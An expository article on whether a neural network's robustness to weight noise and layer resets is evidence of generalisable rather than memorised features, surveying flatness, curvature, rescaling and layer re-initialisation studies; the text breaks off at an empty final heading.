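# Whether robustness to weight perturbation shows that a network learned generalisable features

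## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below using its own weights and passes on the result. The numbers a layer produces for an input are called activations, and together they are the layer's representation of that input.

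A network's weights start at random values. Training then changes them in many small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on a fixed set of examples, the training set. Because the network is meant to give correct answers on other inputs, researchers hold back some examples as a test set. The generalisation gap is the error on the test set minus the error on the training set.

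Researchers can also change a network's weights after training, without retraining it, and measure how much worse it performs. Such a change is called a weight perturbation. Examples include adding random noise to the weights and resetting a whole layer to its values from before training. Performance often drops only a little. Some writers take this as a sign that the network learned general features, meaning properties that are useful for many inputs, including unseen ones, and did not simply memorise its training set. The strength of this evidence depends on what "general" and "memorised" mean, and the literature uses both words in several ways.

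### Three meanings of "general"

A network is general in the everyday sense if it does well on the test set. This describes the network's answers but not how it arrives at them.

Yosinski and colleagues define generality differently in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), calling a feature general if it is useful on other datasets and tasks. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) describes their procedure. A first network is trained on task A. Its lowest few layers are copied into a second network and frozen, so that further training cannot change them. The remaining layers start with random weights and are trained on task B. If the second network does as well on B as the first did on A, the copied layers count as general. The standard example is the lowest layer of an image network, which learns to detect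 edges and blobs of colour from almost any set of photographs. A failure is harder to interpret, because Yosinski and colleagues found that transfer also suffers when copying only some of the layers separates neurons that had adapted to one another.

The third sense concerns mechanism, and means that one part of the network computes the answer for many examples. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) constructs two small networks by hand, one without this property and one with it. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones, and the right answer is the product of the first two entries. The first network has a separate neuron for each training example, which fires only on that example. It gets the whole training set right and outputs zero for everything else. The second has one neuron for each combination of values that the first few entries can take. If only the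 first two entries count, four neurons are enough, and for strings of length 20 each neuron handles more than 260,000 inputs.

A network, or any other learner, can be general in one of these senses and not in another. Nearest neighbours, for example, stores every training example and labels a new input by copying the labels of the closest stored examples. It often does fairly well on test sets, although the only mechanism it shares across examples is a measure of closeness. Conversely, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels, though no better than chance on the test set, can still learn a later task faster. Under other conditions, the earlier training hinders them because their upper layers have specialised.

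### Random labels and grokking

Researchers studying memorisation usually use random-label networks, because these have certainly memorised their training data. To make one, they shuffle the labels on an ordinary set of images, so that a frog may be labelled a truck, and train as before. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks fit such labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error rose towards 90%, the error rate of guessing, as the share of random labels approached one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists. A training procedure that can fit pure noise is not limited to simple functions, so such a limit cannot explain why networks generalise well. Ordinary networks therefore also have the capacity to memorise,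 and how much any one of them used it in training is an open question.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, defined memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and gave nearest neighbours as the model case of a memorising algorithm. The definition is useful but a little loose. In their own experiments, networks trained on random labels learned some images consistently more easily than others, which indicates that these networks also made some use of patterns the images share. A network trained on random labels has to store the labels, but it may still recognise the images by ordinary features.

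In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and later generalises. A network trained on a small task such as addition modulo a prime (clock arithmetic with, say, 97 hours) soon gets every training case right while staying near chance on the rest. After much longer training, it suddenly starts to answer the unseen cases correctly as well. Power and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) credits them with showing that weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, can bring it on consistently. The usual explanation is that a shared rule needs less total weight than a list of separate answers, so penalising large weights favours the rule. Harwani's two networks fit this explanation, since at the same scale, and with a large enough training set, the one with shared neurons has the smaller weights overall. But the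 explanation does not cover every case, because *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking with no weight decay and with weights that grew.

### Two meanings of "memorised"

Saying that a fragile network has "memorised specific settings" can mean two things. It can mean that the network's performance depends on the exact values of its weights, so that a small shift ruins it, or that the network stores individual training examples. A perturbation experiment measures only the dependence on exact weights.

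*Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance* (2026) illustrates the difference. The experimenters drove the weights of digit-recognising networks through 200 small cycles, which left a readable trace of the driving in the weights. The loss on unseen digits did not discernibly change. The networks therefore did not need their exact weight values, yet the new values stored information that the old ones lacked. That information was not a training example, but the case shows that tolerance of small weight changes does not rule out storage.

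People who infer general features from robustness often go from "the network does not rely on precise weights" to "the network has not memorised" without noticing the change in meaning. The second statement is a further claim, though it sounds like a rewording of the first.

Layer resets partly connect the two. A layer reset to its initial values contains nothing learned from the data, so whatever the network can still do does not depend on examples stored in that layer, though it may depend on examples stored in another. But if the network works equally well with the layer's untrained weights, then training that layer contributed nothing that the measure can detect, which makes it hard to credit the layer with general features.

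### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The representation survives the perturbation.
2. A memorised solution would have broken.
3. Nothing else explains the survival.

Therefore the features are general.

Experiments can settle premise 1 if the type of perturbation, its size and the measure of its effect are specified. Loss, accuracy and the ease of reading a property off a layer can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Premise 2 is a claim about networks other than the one being tested. Premise 3 requires ruling out other explanations: the solution lies in a flat region, where the loss rises slowly in every direction; several parts of the network carry the same information; or the structure responsible was there before training.

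Few authors write the argument down in this form, but parts of it are common. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) give an early and unusually explicit version of premise 2 in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They ask the reader to imagine two networks trained on the same structured dataset, one that memorises each label and one that finds the structure. Because a list of labels takes longer to describe than a rule, the memorising network should use more of its capacity, and a random disturbance is then more likely to hit something it depends on. A footnote adds the condition that the memorising network uses a non-negligible share of its capacity, which matters for very large networks with small training sets. Their experiments bear out the expectation for activations, but they did not disturb the weights, so applying it to weights takes a further step.

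Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, start from weights. They reset whole layers, either to their own initial values (re-initialisation) or to fresh random draws (re-randomisation), and found that many networks hardly suffered from the first. Their reasoning goes by way of counting. If a fraction ρ of a network's m weights can return to values chosen before the data arrived, at a cost of at most ε in training error, then the network has in effect only (1 − ρ)m weights that depend on the data. Classical theory bounds the true error R by the training error R̂ plus a penalty B that grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number n of examples. For the network with its robust layers reset, the bound becomes

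R ≤ R̂ + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n).

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on counting weights are usually too loose to guarantee anything for networks of realistic size, and that the guarantee covers the reset network, not the original. They draw a conclusion about complexity and don't claim that the surviving features are general. A reader who concludes that the features are general has to add premises 2 and 3. The method is still in use. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) applies both kinds of reset to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights.

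A related argument measures complexity by the precision of the weights rather than their number. If small changes to the weights barely change the loss, a few digits per weight are enough to specify the solution, and a short description suggests a simple function. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trace this idea to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, but argue that flatness is not a universal guide to generalisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still presents the link from flat minima to robust weights to lower effective complexity as an intuition.

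*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves a result for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between their layers. Among solutions that compute the same function, those whose performance drops least under weight noise have representations that follow the structure of the task. This supports a link between robustness and representation, but these representations are "task-specific", which Yosinski and colleagues treat as the opposite of general.

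Salah and Yevick (2025) reason in the same way in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*. They followed a small network as it learned addition modulo 53 and, at various points, switched off random neurons during testing (dropout). After about 1,000 rounds of training, even light dropout hurt test accuracy. After 1,500, when the network had generalised, it could lose up to a fifth of its neurons with little effect. They propose using curves of accuracy against dropout rate to forecast grokking. But the curves measure accuracy on the test set, which was close to zero with or without dropout while the network was only memorising. Accuracy had almost no room to fall at that stage, so the curves don't show whether the memorised solution was fragile. Testing that would require the same curves for the training set.

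Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, test something close to premise 2. They injected noise into the first-layer activations of language models and measured how far the later layers returned to their undisturbed state. The later layers recovered less well on passages that the models could recite word for word from their training data. In the OLMo family, however, memorised passages were also more robust to noise in the more capable models, so sensitivity varies even among memorised passages. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to inputs in its "Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis", which predicts that slightly corrupting the prompt should make performance collapse abruptly on a memorised text but decline gradually on an understood one. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*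 (2025) looks for the same distinction in the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

Activation noise, dropout and corrupted prompts each disturb a network differently from weight noise, so a result for one is at best weak evidence about the others.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose a network is only a lookup table. It stores the yes-or-no answer for each training example in 101 separate places and replies by majority vote. If a perturbation flips each stored copy independently with a probability of 30%, the vote on a given example is wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The table survives this large perturbation but is still useless on new inputs, so Premise 2 is false of it. Morcos and colleagues noted that a memorising network with spare capacity could become robust to dropout in this way, by copying information to several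 places. They added that training would encourage only as many copies as were needed to withstand the training noise, so stronger damage should still expose such a network. This is a reason to think heavily copied tables are rare in networks trained without noise, but it does not help when we don't know how a network was trained.

The second case is a network that returns its input unchanged. It multiplies the input by 10,001, separately multiplies it by 10,000, and subtracts the second result from the first. The answer is exact for every number, so the rule is clearly not memorised. Raising the first weight by 0.1 per cent makes the output about eleven times the correct value. The same change to a network with a single weight of 1 would put the output off by only 0.1 per cent. The two networks compute the same function and generalise equally well, so the difference in fragility comes entirely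 from how their weights implement it.

A milder version of the second case occurs in real networks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights of language models at different stages of pre-training. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, even though the undisturbed model kept improving. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found something similar when it disturbed networks by training them further on noisy data. Of two sets of networks that had both mastered modular arithmetic, one kept about 95% of its test accuracy and the other dropped to about 75%.

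### Survival as evidence

Robustness to weight perturbation doesn't prove that a network learned generalisable features, because a memorised solution can survive perturbation and a general one can break. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a layer's activations, have a similar limitation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that a successful probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for the kind of representation it is supposed to reveal, since a rich enough jumble of features will also let a probe succeed. People still use probes, with additional checks, and it is sensible to ask how much robustness should change one's opinion.

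The answer depends on two probabilities: how likely survival is if the features are general, and how likely it is if the network memorised. Take some made-up figures. Let the first be 0.9 and the second 0.6, and suppose that before the experiment the two hypotheses seemed equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of general features after survival as

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

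Survival raises the probability that the network learned generalisable features from 50% to 60%. Failure would have been more informative, because it would have lowered the probability to 20%. If only one in twenty memorising networks survived, survival would raise the probability from 50% to about 95%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how often memorising networks survive, which is premise 2 in a weaker and more defensible form. We can't estimate that rate by testing the network in question. We have to estimate it from networks known to have memorised, using the same perturbation at the same strength. Networks of the same architecture trained on random labels are the obvious candidates.

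Very faint noise leaves every network intact and very strong noise destroys them all, so at either extreme the two probabilities are nearly equal and the result means little. The test can discriminate only at intermediate strengths, and perhaps not even there. Harwani proves that the two hand-built networks described above, the lookup table and the shared rule, have the same total curvature, so small random noise in the weights raises their training loss by the same amount on average.

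Repeating the test on one network with new noise helps less than independent evidence would. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the one in the example, would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. Five noise samples applied to one network are not independent, because if the network is a lookup table with 101 copies of every answer, it will survive all five.

Premise 3 affects the calculation through the choice of hypotheses. The calculation treats a network as either general or memorising, but most trained networks are probably some of each. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) finds a latent ability to generalise in the layers of networks that had memorised. Flat minima, redundancy and untrained structure can occur in either kind of network. When a memorising network has any of them, it is more likely to survive perturbation,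 which makes survival weaker evidence of generalisable features.

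## Adding noise to weights and measuring the damage

To run a noise test, researchers choose which weights to disturb, how large to make the noise, and how to measure the damage. These choices vary between studies, and a network that looks robust under one set can look fragile under another.

The experimenter first chooses whether to add noise to all the weights, one layer, or part of a layer. She draws a random number for each chosen weight, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, and multiplies it by a factor that sets the size of the noise. She adds the results to the weights, runs the network on a fixed set of inputs, and compares its loss or accuracy with the value before the noise. Then she restores the weights and repeats the test with fresh noise, because one draw may happen to do little harm.

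In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. They averaged the results over ten noise draws and three separately trained copies of the network. Without noise, the network classified 79.3% of the test images correctly. Noise of size 0.02 (on a scale explained below) reduced this to 77.2%, 0.03 to 72.0%, 0.05 to 56.2% and 0.07 to 47.1%. Whether the network seems robust therefore depends on the noise size tested. At 0.07, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points between noise draws and 3.6 between trained copies, so a single noise draw on one copy could easily mislead.

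### Random and worst-case noise

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines average-case sharpness as the mean rise in loss under random noise, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise from any perturbation within a given radius. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at nearby weights where it is high as well as at the current weights, approximates this maximum with a single step in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest.

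Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, prove an upper limit on the damage, which avoids the search. Suppose that no weight in one hidden layer moves by more than ε. The difference between the network's scores for two classes then changes by at most

ε × A × P × D,

where A is the sum of the activations entering the layer, P is the most that the later hidden layers can magnify a change, and D is the total absolute difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer. If this product is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best class, no perturbation of that size can change the answer.

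### Loss, accuracy and probes

Loss often responds to noise before accuracy does. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 before the noise and 0.6 afterwards. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the answer is still right. On an image where two classes are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change the answer while the loss barely changes.

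A probe tests whether a property is still readable from a layer's activations, so noise in later layers cannot affect the result. If the noise is in the probed layer or an earlier one, the experimenter must either keep the old probe or train a new one on the disturbed activations. An old probe can fail because the noise has moved the information to a different combination of neurons. A new probe would still detect the information, but the network's later layers, whose weights fit the undisturbed activations, might not be able to use it. A new probe can therefore succeed even when the network no longer works.

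The argument's second premise, that a memorised solution would have broken, is about damage on the training set, which shows whether the network's fit to those examples depends on exact weight values. Damage on the test set shows whether performance on new inputs survives the noise, but a network that has only memorised performs no better than chance on those inputs even before noise is added.

Training loss and test accuracy can also rank networks differently. In another experiment, Jacobson and colleagues trained several networks with different amounts of weight noise and then tested them all under noise. The network trained with the most noise had the highest training loss and the best test accuracy.

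### Curvature and the trace formula

With a single weight, the loss is a curve, and its curvature is its second derivative. If the loss near a minimum is ½kw², the curvature is k, and moving the weight by δ from the minimum raises the loss by ½kδ². With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction of movement. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures along the individual weights, and its trace, tr(H), is their sum. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A minimum is flat if such measures are small and sharp if they are large. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that definitions of flatness vary. Some use the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays low, and others use the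 highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum.

The trace predicts the average damage from small random noise. If the noise moves each weight w<sub>i</sub> by δ<sub>i</sub>, and g<sub>i</sub> is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ g<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub> + ½ Σ H<sub>ij</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>.

At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term vanishes. If the noise on each weight is independent with standard deviation s, the average of δ<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>j</sub> is zero for two different weights and s² when i and j are the same. Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

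average loss after noise ≈ L(w) + (s²/2) tr(H).

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the formula this way in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. Doubling the noise quadruples the damage. For worst-case noise of total length ρ at a minimum, the estimated damage is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

These estimates can differ greatly. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in all the others, so the trace is 1,000. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 per weight has a total length of about 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.000005 on average. A perturbation of the same length in one of the ten curved directions raises it by 0.5, a hundred thousand times as much, because random noise spreads over all the directions and nearly all of them have no curvature.

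The formula holds only for small noise, but larger noise can predict generalisation better. Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of trained networks in which one was both flatter and smaller in total weight than the other, and so should have had the smaller generalisation gap. For one image architecture, this prediction was wrong in 49.5% of pairs when they measured flatness by the trace, but in 3.4% when they measured it by adding noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. In most of their comparisons, the size of the noise mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. None of the measures they tried worked for one architecture.

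Another limitation is that the trace formula describes only the average loss over the training set. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example with three identical inputs, two labelled as class 1 and one as class 0. The best a network can do is give class 1 a probability of two thirds, where the slopes of the three losses cancel but none is zero. Opazo then shrinks the input by 1%, which in this model has the same effect as shrinking the weights by 1%. The loss on a class 1 example rises more than 210 times as much as an estimate based only on curvature allows. A small average rise can therefore hide large changes on individual examples, which is a serious omission in a test for memorisation.

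### The rescaling problem

The noise tests described so far assume that a given amount of noise means the same thing in every network. Dinh and colleagues showed that it does not. A single neuron is enough to see why. Let its output be

f = a·relu(w·x),

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With w = a = 1, the output for x = 1 is 1. With w = 10 and a = 0.1 it is also 1, and the two settings agree for every other input as well.

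If we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 to both weights, the output changes by approximately a times the noise in w plus w times the noise in a. The standard deviation of that change is therefore about 0.05 × √(a² + w²), which is about 0.07 for the first setting and 0.5 for the second.

The trace of the Hessian changes in the same way. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the trace is a² + w², which is 2 in the first setting and about 100 in the second. The predicted rise in loss is 0.0025 in the first and 0.125 in the second, although the neuron computes the same function in both.

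One can do the same to whole layers, because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, but the curvature falls by a factor of α² in the first layer's weights and rises by the same factor in the second's. Unless the Hessian is zero, one can choose α to make its largest eigenvalue or its trace as large as one likes.

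Measuring the highest loss within a fixed distance does not help. One can shrink a layer's weights until zero lies within that distance, and a network with a zeroed layer ignores its input. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does not help either, since Dinh and colleagues prove that it is infinite at every minimum of these networks. They ask for definitions of flatness that account for the different ways weights can represent the same function, and do not conclude that flatness is unrelated to generalisation.

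A robustness figure therefore means little until the experimenter has justified the noise scale. Otherwise, a network with general features and unbalanced layers may look more fragile than a memorising network with balanced ones. Training with weight decay can reduce the imbalance. In the example, weight decay penalises a² + w², which for this function is smallest when the two weights are equal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may balance the layers of larger networks similarly.

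The size of the weights differs greatly between layers of a trained network. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list the standard deviation of the weights in each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It is 0.056 in the first layer and 0.0023 in the first of the fully connected layers near the output. Noise of size 0.01 in every layer would be less than a fifth of a typical weight in the first layer, but more than four times a typical weight in that fully connected layer.

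### Scaling the noise to the weights

The usual remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weights. If each weight of the neuron above receives noise with a standard deviation of 5% of its own size, the output changes by about 0.07 in both settings. *ASAM* (2021) introduced a measure of this kind, called adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that rescaling the weights in ways that preserve the function does not change adaptive sharpness.

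Other researchers scale the noise to a group of weights. Cheney and colleagues used the spread of the weights in each layer, which accounts for rescaling a whole layer but not for rescaling a single neuron. Jacobson and colleagues used the largest weight in each filter (a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image). They did so because they were studying analogue chips that store weights as electrical conductances within a limited range, where errors are roughly a fixed fraction of that range. Researchers studying memorisation have no device to set the scale, but they can at least require that two weight settings that compute the same function get the same score.

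Noise proportional to each weight does not always pass this test. Many classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose there are two classes, with weights 1 and −1, and the input is 1, so the scores differ by 2. Weights of 11 and 9 give the same difference, and the probabilities are the same for every input. Noise of 5% moves the difference by about 0.07 with the first pair of weights and 0.7 with the second. Fixed noise of 0.05 would move it by about 0.07 with both, so here proportional noise causes the discrepancy it was meant to remove.

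Opazo found the same weakness in a widely used approximation to relative flatness, a measure that multiplies curvature by the size of a layer's weights. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights can make the approximation arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles it on average, compared with weights centred on their mean. Subtracting the mean across classes first removes the effect.

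A classifier's overall confidence also distorts measurements of sharpness. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its final weights by a large number pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The loss and the adaptive sharpness both fall towards zero, while the predicted classes stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the classifier's output scores by their spread.

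More general solutions exist, but they are harder to apply. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance in weight space with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. With the exact matrix, smoothly re-expressing the weights does not change the measure. With the estimate used in the experiments, rescaling a layer still changes the result, though much less than it changes ordinary curvature. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on how evenly the curvature is spread over directions. Rescaling layers does not change this measure, but non-linear changes to the way the weights are expressed do. The Fisher–Rao norm, one of three measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues used, is invariant only in architectures that meet its assumptions.

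A measure that passes all these tests could still be unrelated to generalisation, because invariance ensures only that networks with different scores compute different functions.

### Early measurements by depth

Some of the first noise experiments compared layers within a network. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, added noise to one layer at a time in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.25 cut accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.7 in the first layer but by only about 0.02 in the fifth.

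Their explanation was that disturbances grow as they pass through the network, so one that starts in an early layer has more layers to grow through. They had proved that this growth is exponential in depth for networks with random weights, if the weights are large enough. If that is the cause, later layers would look more robust than earlier ones even in a network that had learned nothing, so the difference would not be evidence of general features.

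Cheney and colleagues tried disturbing all of AlexNet's layers at once but found that the effect depended heavily on the layer, so they too tested one at a time. They measured how often the correct label was among the network's five best guesses on a set of validation images. Without any damage, this was 79%. Setting a random half of the first layer's weights to zero reduced it to 27%, while the same damage to the third, fourth or fifth layer left it at 71% or more. Gaussian noise as large as the spread of a layer's own weights reduced performance by less than 6% in any layer after the second.

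They doubted that depth alone explained the pattern, because robustness levelled off from the third layer to the fifth instead of continuing to rise. They suggested that neurons in later layers draw on several inputs carrying overlapping information, while the first layer receives only pixels. VGG-16, a network with twice as many layers, showed a similar overall trend, except that its second layer was far more robust than its position would suggest. Adding noise as large as the weights' own spread to that layer reduced performance by only 3.6%.

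## Resetting whole layers

Resetting a layer replaces all of its trained weights, whereas adding noise usually leaves some trace of them. A reset therefore tests whether the network needs anything that the layer learned. It also removes the need to choose a noise size, but the rescaling problem remains. If a layer's weights have doubled in overall scale and the next layer's have halved, resetting the first layer gives the next one inputs half as large as its weights are suited to.

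Some researchers reset layers during training to improve generalisation, and others rewind them to erase memorised examples. The experiments below use resets only for measurement, with no training afterwards.

### Re-initialisation and re-randomisation

Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of all of a network's weights before training, and more copies as training went on. After 100 passes through the training set, they put one layer back to its saved initial values, left the other layers as they were, and measured the error on the test set. They did this for each layer in turn. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the trained weights of a three-layer network f, and W₂⁰ stands for the initial weights of its second layer, re-initialising that layer turns

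f(W₁, W₂, W₃) into f(W₁, W₂⁰, W₃).

Re-randomisation replaces W₂ with new draws from the distribution that W₂⁰ came from. Both resets remove everything that training did to the layer, but re-randomisation also removes the random values the layer started with.

The 2019 version of the paper calls a layer "ambient" if re-initialising it barely affects performance and "critical" if performance falls to around the level of guessing. The 2022 journal version calls ambient layers "robust", which is more ambiguous because the word also describes whole networks.

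One of the networks was a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Any layer above the first could be reset to its initial weights with little loss of accuracy. But giving any layer, including these, new random weights reduced accuracy to chance.

The two results are compatible because the layers train together, each one adjusting to the outputs of the layer below. Suppose a trained layer responds to an image with 10,000 outputs, each either +1 or −1. The next layer recognises the image by multiplying each output by the sign that output has after training and averaging the products, which gives a score of exactly 1. If training flipped only 1% of the outputs, resetting the layer to its initial weights gives a score of 0.98, and the next layer still recognises the image. Fresh random weights produce signs unrelated to the trained ones, so about half the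 products are negative and the score is typically within 0.01 or 0.02 of zero.

The MNIST network therefore needs the random values that an ambient layer had at the start, but not the changes that training made to them. It depends strongly on those exact values, even though they contain nothing about the training data. Such a layer counts as memorised if "memorised" means "relies on specific settings", but not if it means "stores training examples".

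On MNIST, the layers above the first were all ambient only when the network was wide enough. A plausible reason is that in a wide layer many weights each contribute a small part of the change in output, so each can stay close to its starting value.

### How far ambient layers move during training

If that reason is correct, training should change ambient layers least. Zhang and colleagues report that in many cases these layers do hardly change, but the pattern is inconsistent. In the fully connected MNIST networks, there was no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and whether the layer was robust to re-initialisation. In the image network VGG16, trained on CIFAR10, the more robust upper layers had moved less on an overall measure of distance, but the largest change to any single weight was big in the top layers, even though they were robust. In ResNet50, a deeper network,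 critical layers had moved slightly further than the others. That relation became unclear when training included weight decay and batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range.

Resetting a layer to a copy saved partway through training was not always milder than resetting it to its starting weights. In some networks trained with weight decay and batch normalisation, putting a layer back to its state after the first pass through the data did more harm than putting it back to its state before training. In ResNet50 on CIFAR10, some layers were further from their starting values after the first pass than at the end. A possible explanation is that the first pass pushed the weights a long way and later training brought them part of the way back. This explanation fits the ImageNet results less well.

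Inspecting a layer's weights is not a reliable substitute for the reset experiment. Researchers have proposed many measures that grade layers as strong or weak from their weights, without running data through the network. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* tested such measures under control conditions built from critical and robust layers and found that they lost predictive power.

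### Resetting blocks in residual networks

ResNet50 is a residual network, a type of network that groups its layers into blocks. Each block receives a representation x, computes a correction F(x), and outputs x + F(x). The path that carries x forward unchanged is called a skip connection. If F stops working properly, later blocks still receive x plus whatever F outputs.

The blocks form stages, and the first block in each stage also changes the size of the representation, so x cannot pass through it unaltered. Zhang and colleagues re-initialised each of the other blocks in turn. They also trained new networks in which all of those other blocks were either frozen at their random initial values or absent. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

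| Network | Task | Fully trained | One block re-initialised (average) | Blocks removed before training | Blocks frozen throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 9.23 | 11.74 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 41.50 | 44.36 |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR10 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.23 | 9.21 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 41.50 | 36.03 |
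| ResNet152 | CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.23 | 9.17 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 41.50 | 35.75 |

Re-initialising a block of ResNet50 added, on average, 1.37 percentage points to the error on CIFAR10 and 3.80 points on ImageNet, a much harder task with a thousand classes of photograph. The increase on ImageNet was nearly three times as large in points, but slightly smaller as a share of the network's original error (11% against 16%). Depth has a clearer effect than task difficulty. Resetting a block of ResNet152, which has about three times as many layers, added only 0.20 points on CIFAR10 and 0.68 on ImageNet. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks exceeds the average damage, so some blocks must matter far more than others.

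Zhang and colleagues trained all of these networks without batch normalisation or weight decay, to exclude the separate effects these have on the weights. This made the networks less accurate, since ResNet50's error on ImageNet falls to about 25% when both are used. The division between ambient and critical layers remained pronounced when they added both.

Residual networks can also stay accurate after re-randomisation, unlike the MNIST network. In a side experiment on resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake, Zhang and colleagues took a trained residual network with four stages of four blocks each. Every time it classified an image, they picked one block in each stage and gave it random weights from a small set prepared in advance. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR10 images dropped only from 90.08% to 88.24%, even though a quarter of the blocks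 had random weights each time. So most of those blocks cannot have depended heavily on their particular starting values. The skip connections are the obvious explanation, because they pass on the earlier blocks' output whatever the random block adds.

### Resetting several layers at once

Apart from that last experiment, the results so far concern one reset at a time. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of a network together, it usually failed. A fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers tolerated resetting any single layer above the first, but not all of them at once. On CIFAR10, ResNet18, the shallowest residual network they tried, coped fairly well when they reset every block except the first in each stage. The deeper residual networks did not, even though resetting a single block harmed them least.

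This is less surprising given that ResNet50 has twelve such blocks. If the increases in error from single resets added up, resetting all twelve would raise the error on CIFAR10 by about 16 points. The increase can be larger if each block compensates for damage to the others.

Networks tolerated resetting several layers better when the resets were spaced out. In the MNIST network, resetting every other layer left performance largely intact, so about half the layers could be reset at once. Resetting every other block also worked better in the residual networks. But these groupings could not have been predicted from the single-layer results, and finding the best one would mean trying every combination.

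The failure of joint resets limits the counting argument described earlier, which replaces the number of weights m by (1 − ρ)m. Here ρ must be the fraction of weights that can all return to their initial values at the same time. If nine out of ten layers are ambient when reset individually, ρ is still not 0.9. In the networks here, the best groupings allowed about half of the layers to be reset together. Training examples stored across several layers could likewise survive every single-layer reset and disappear only in a joint one.

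### Frozen blocks and missing blocks

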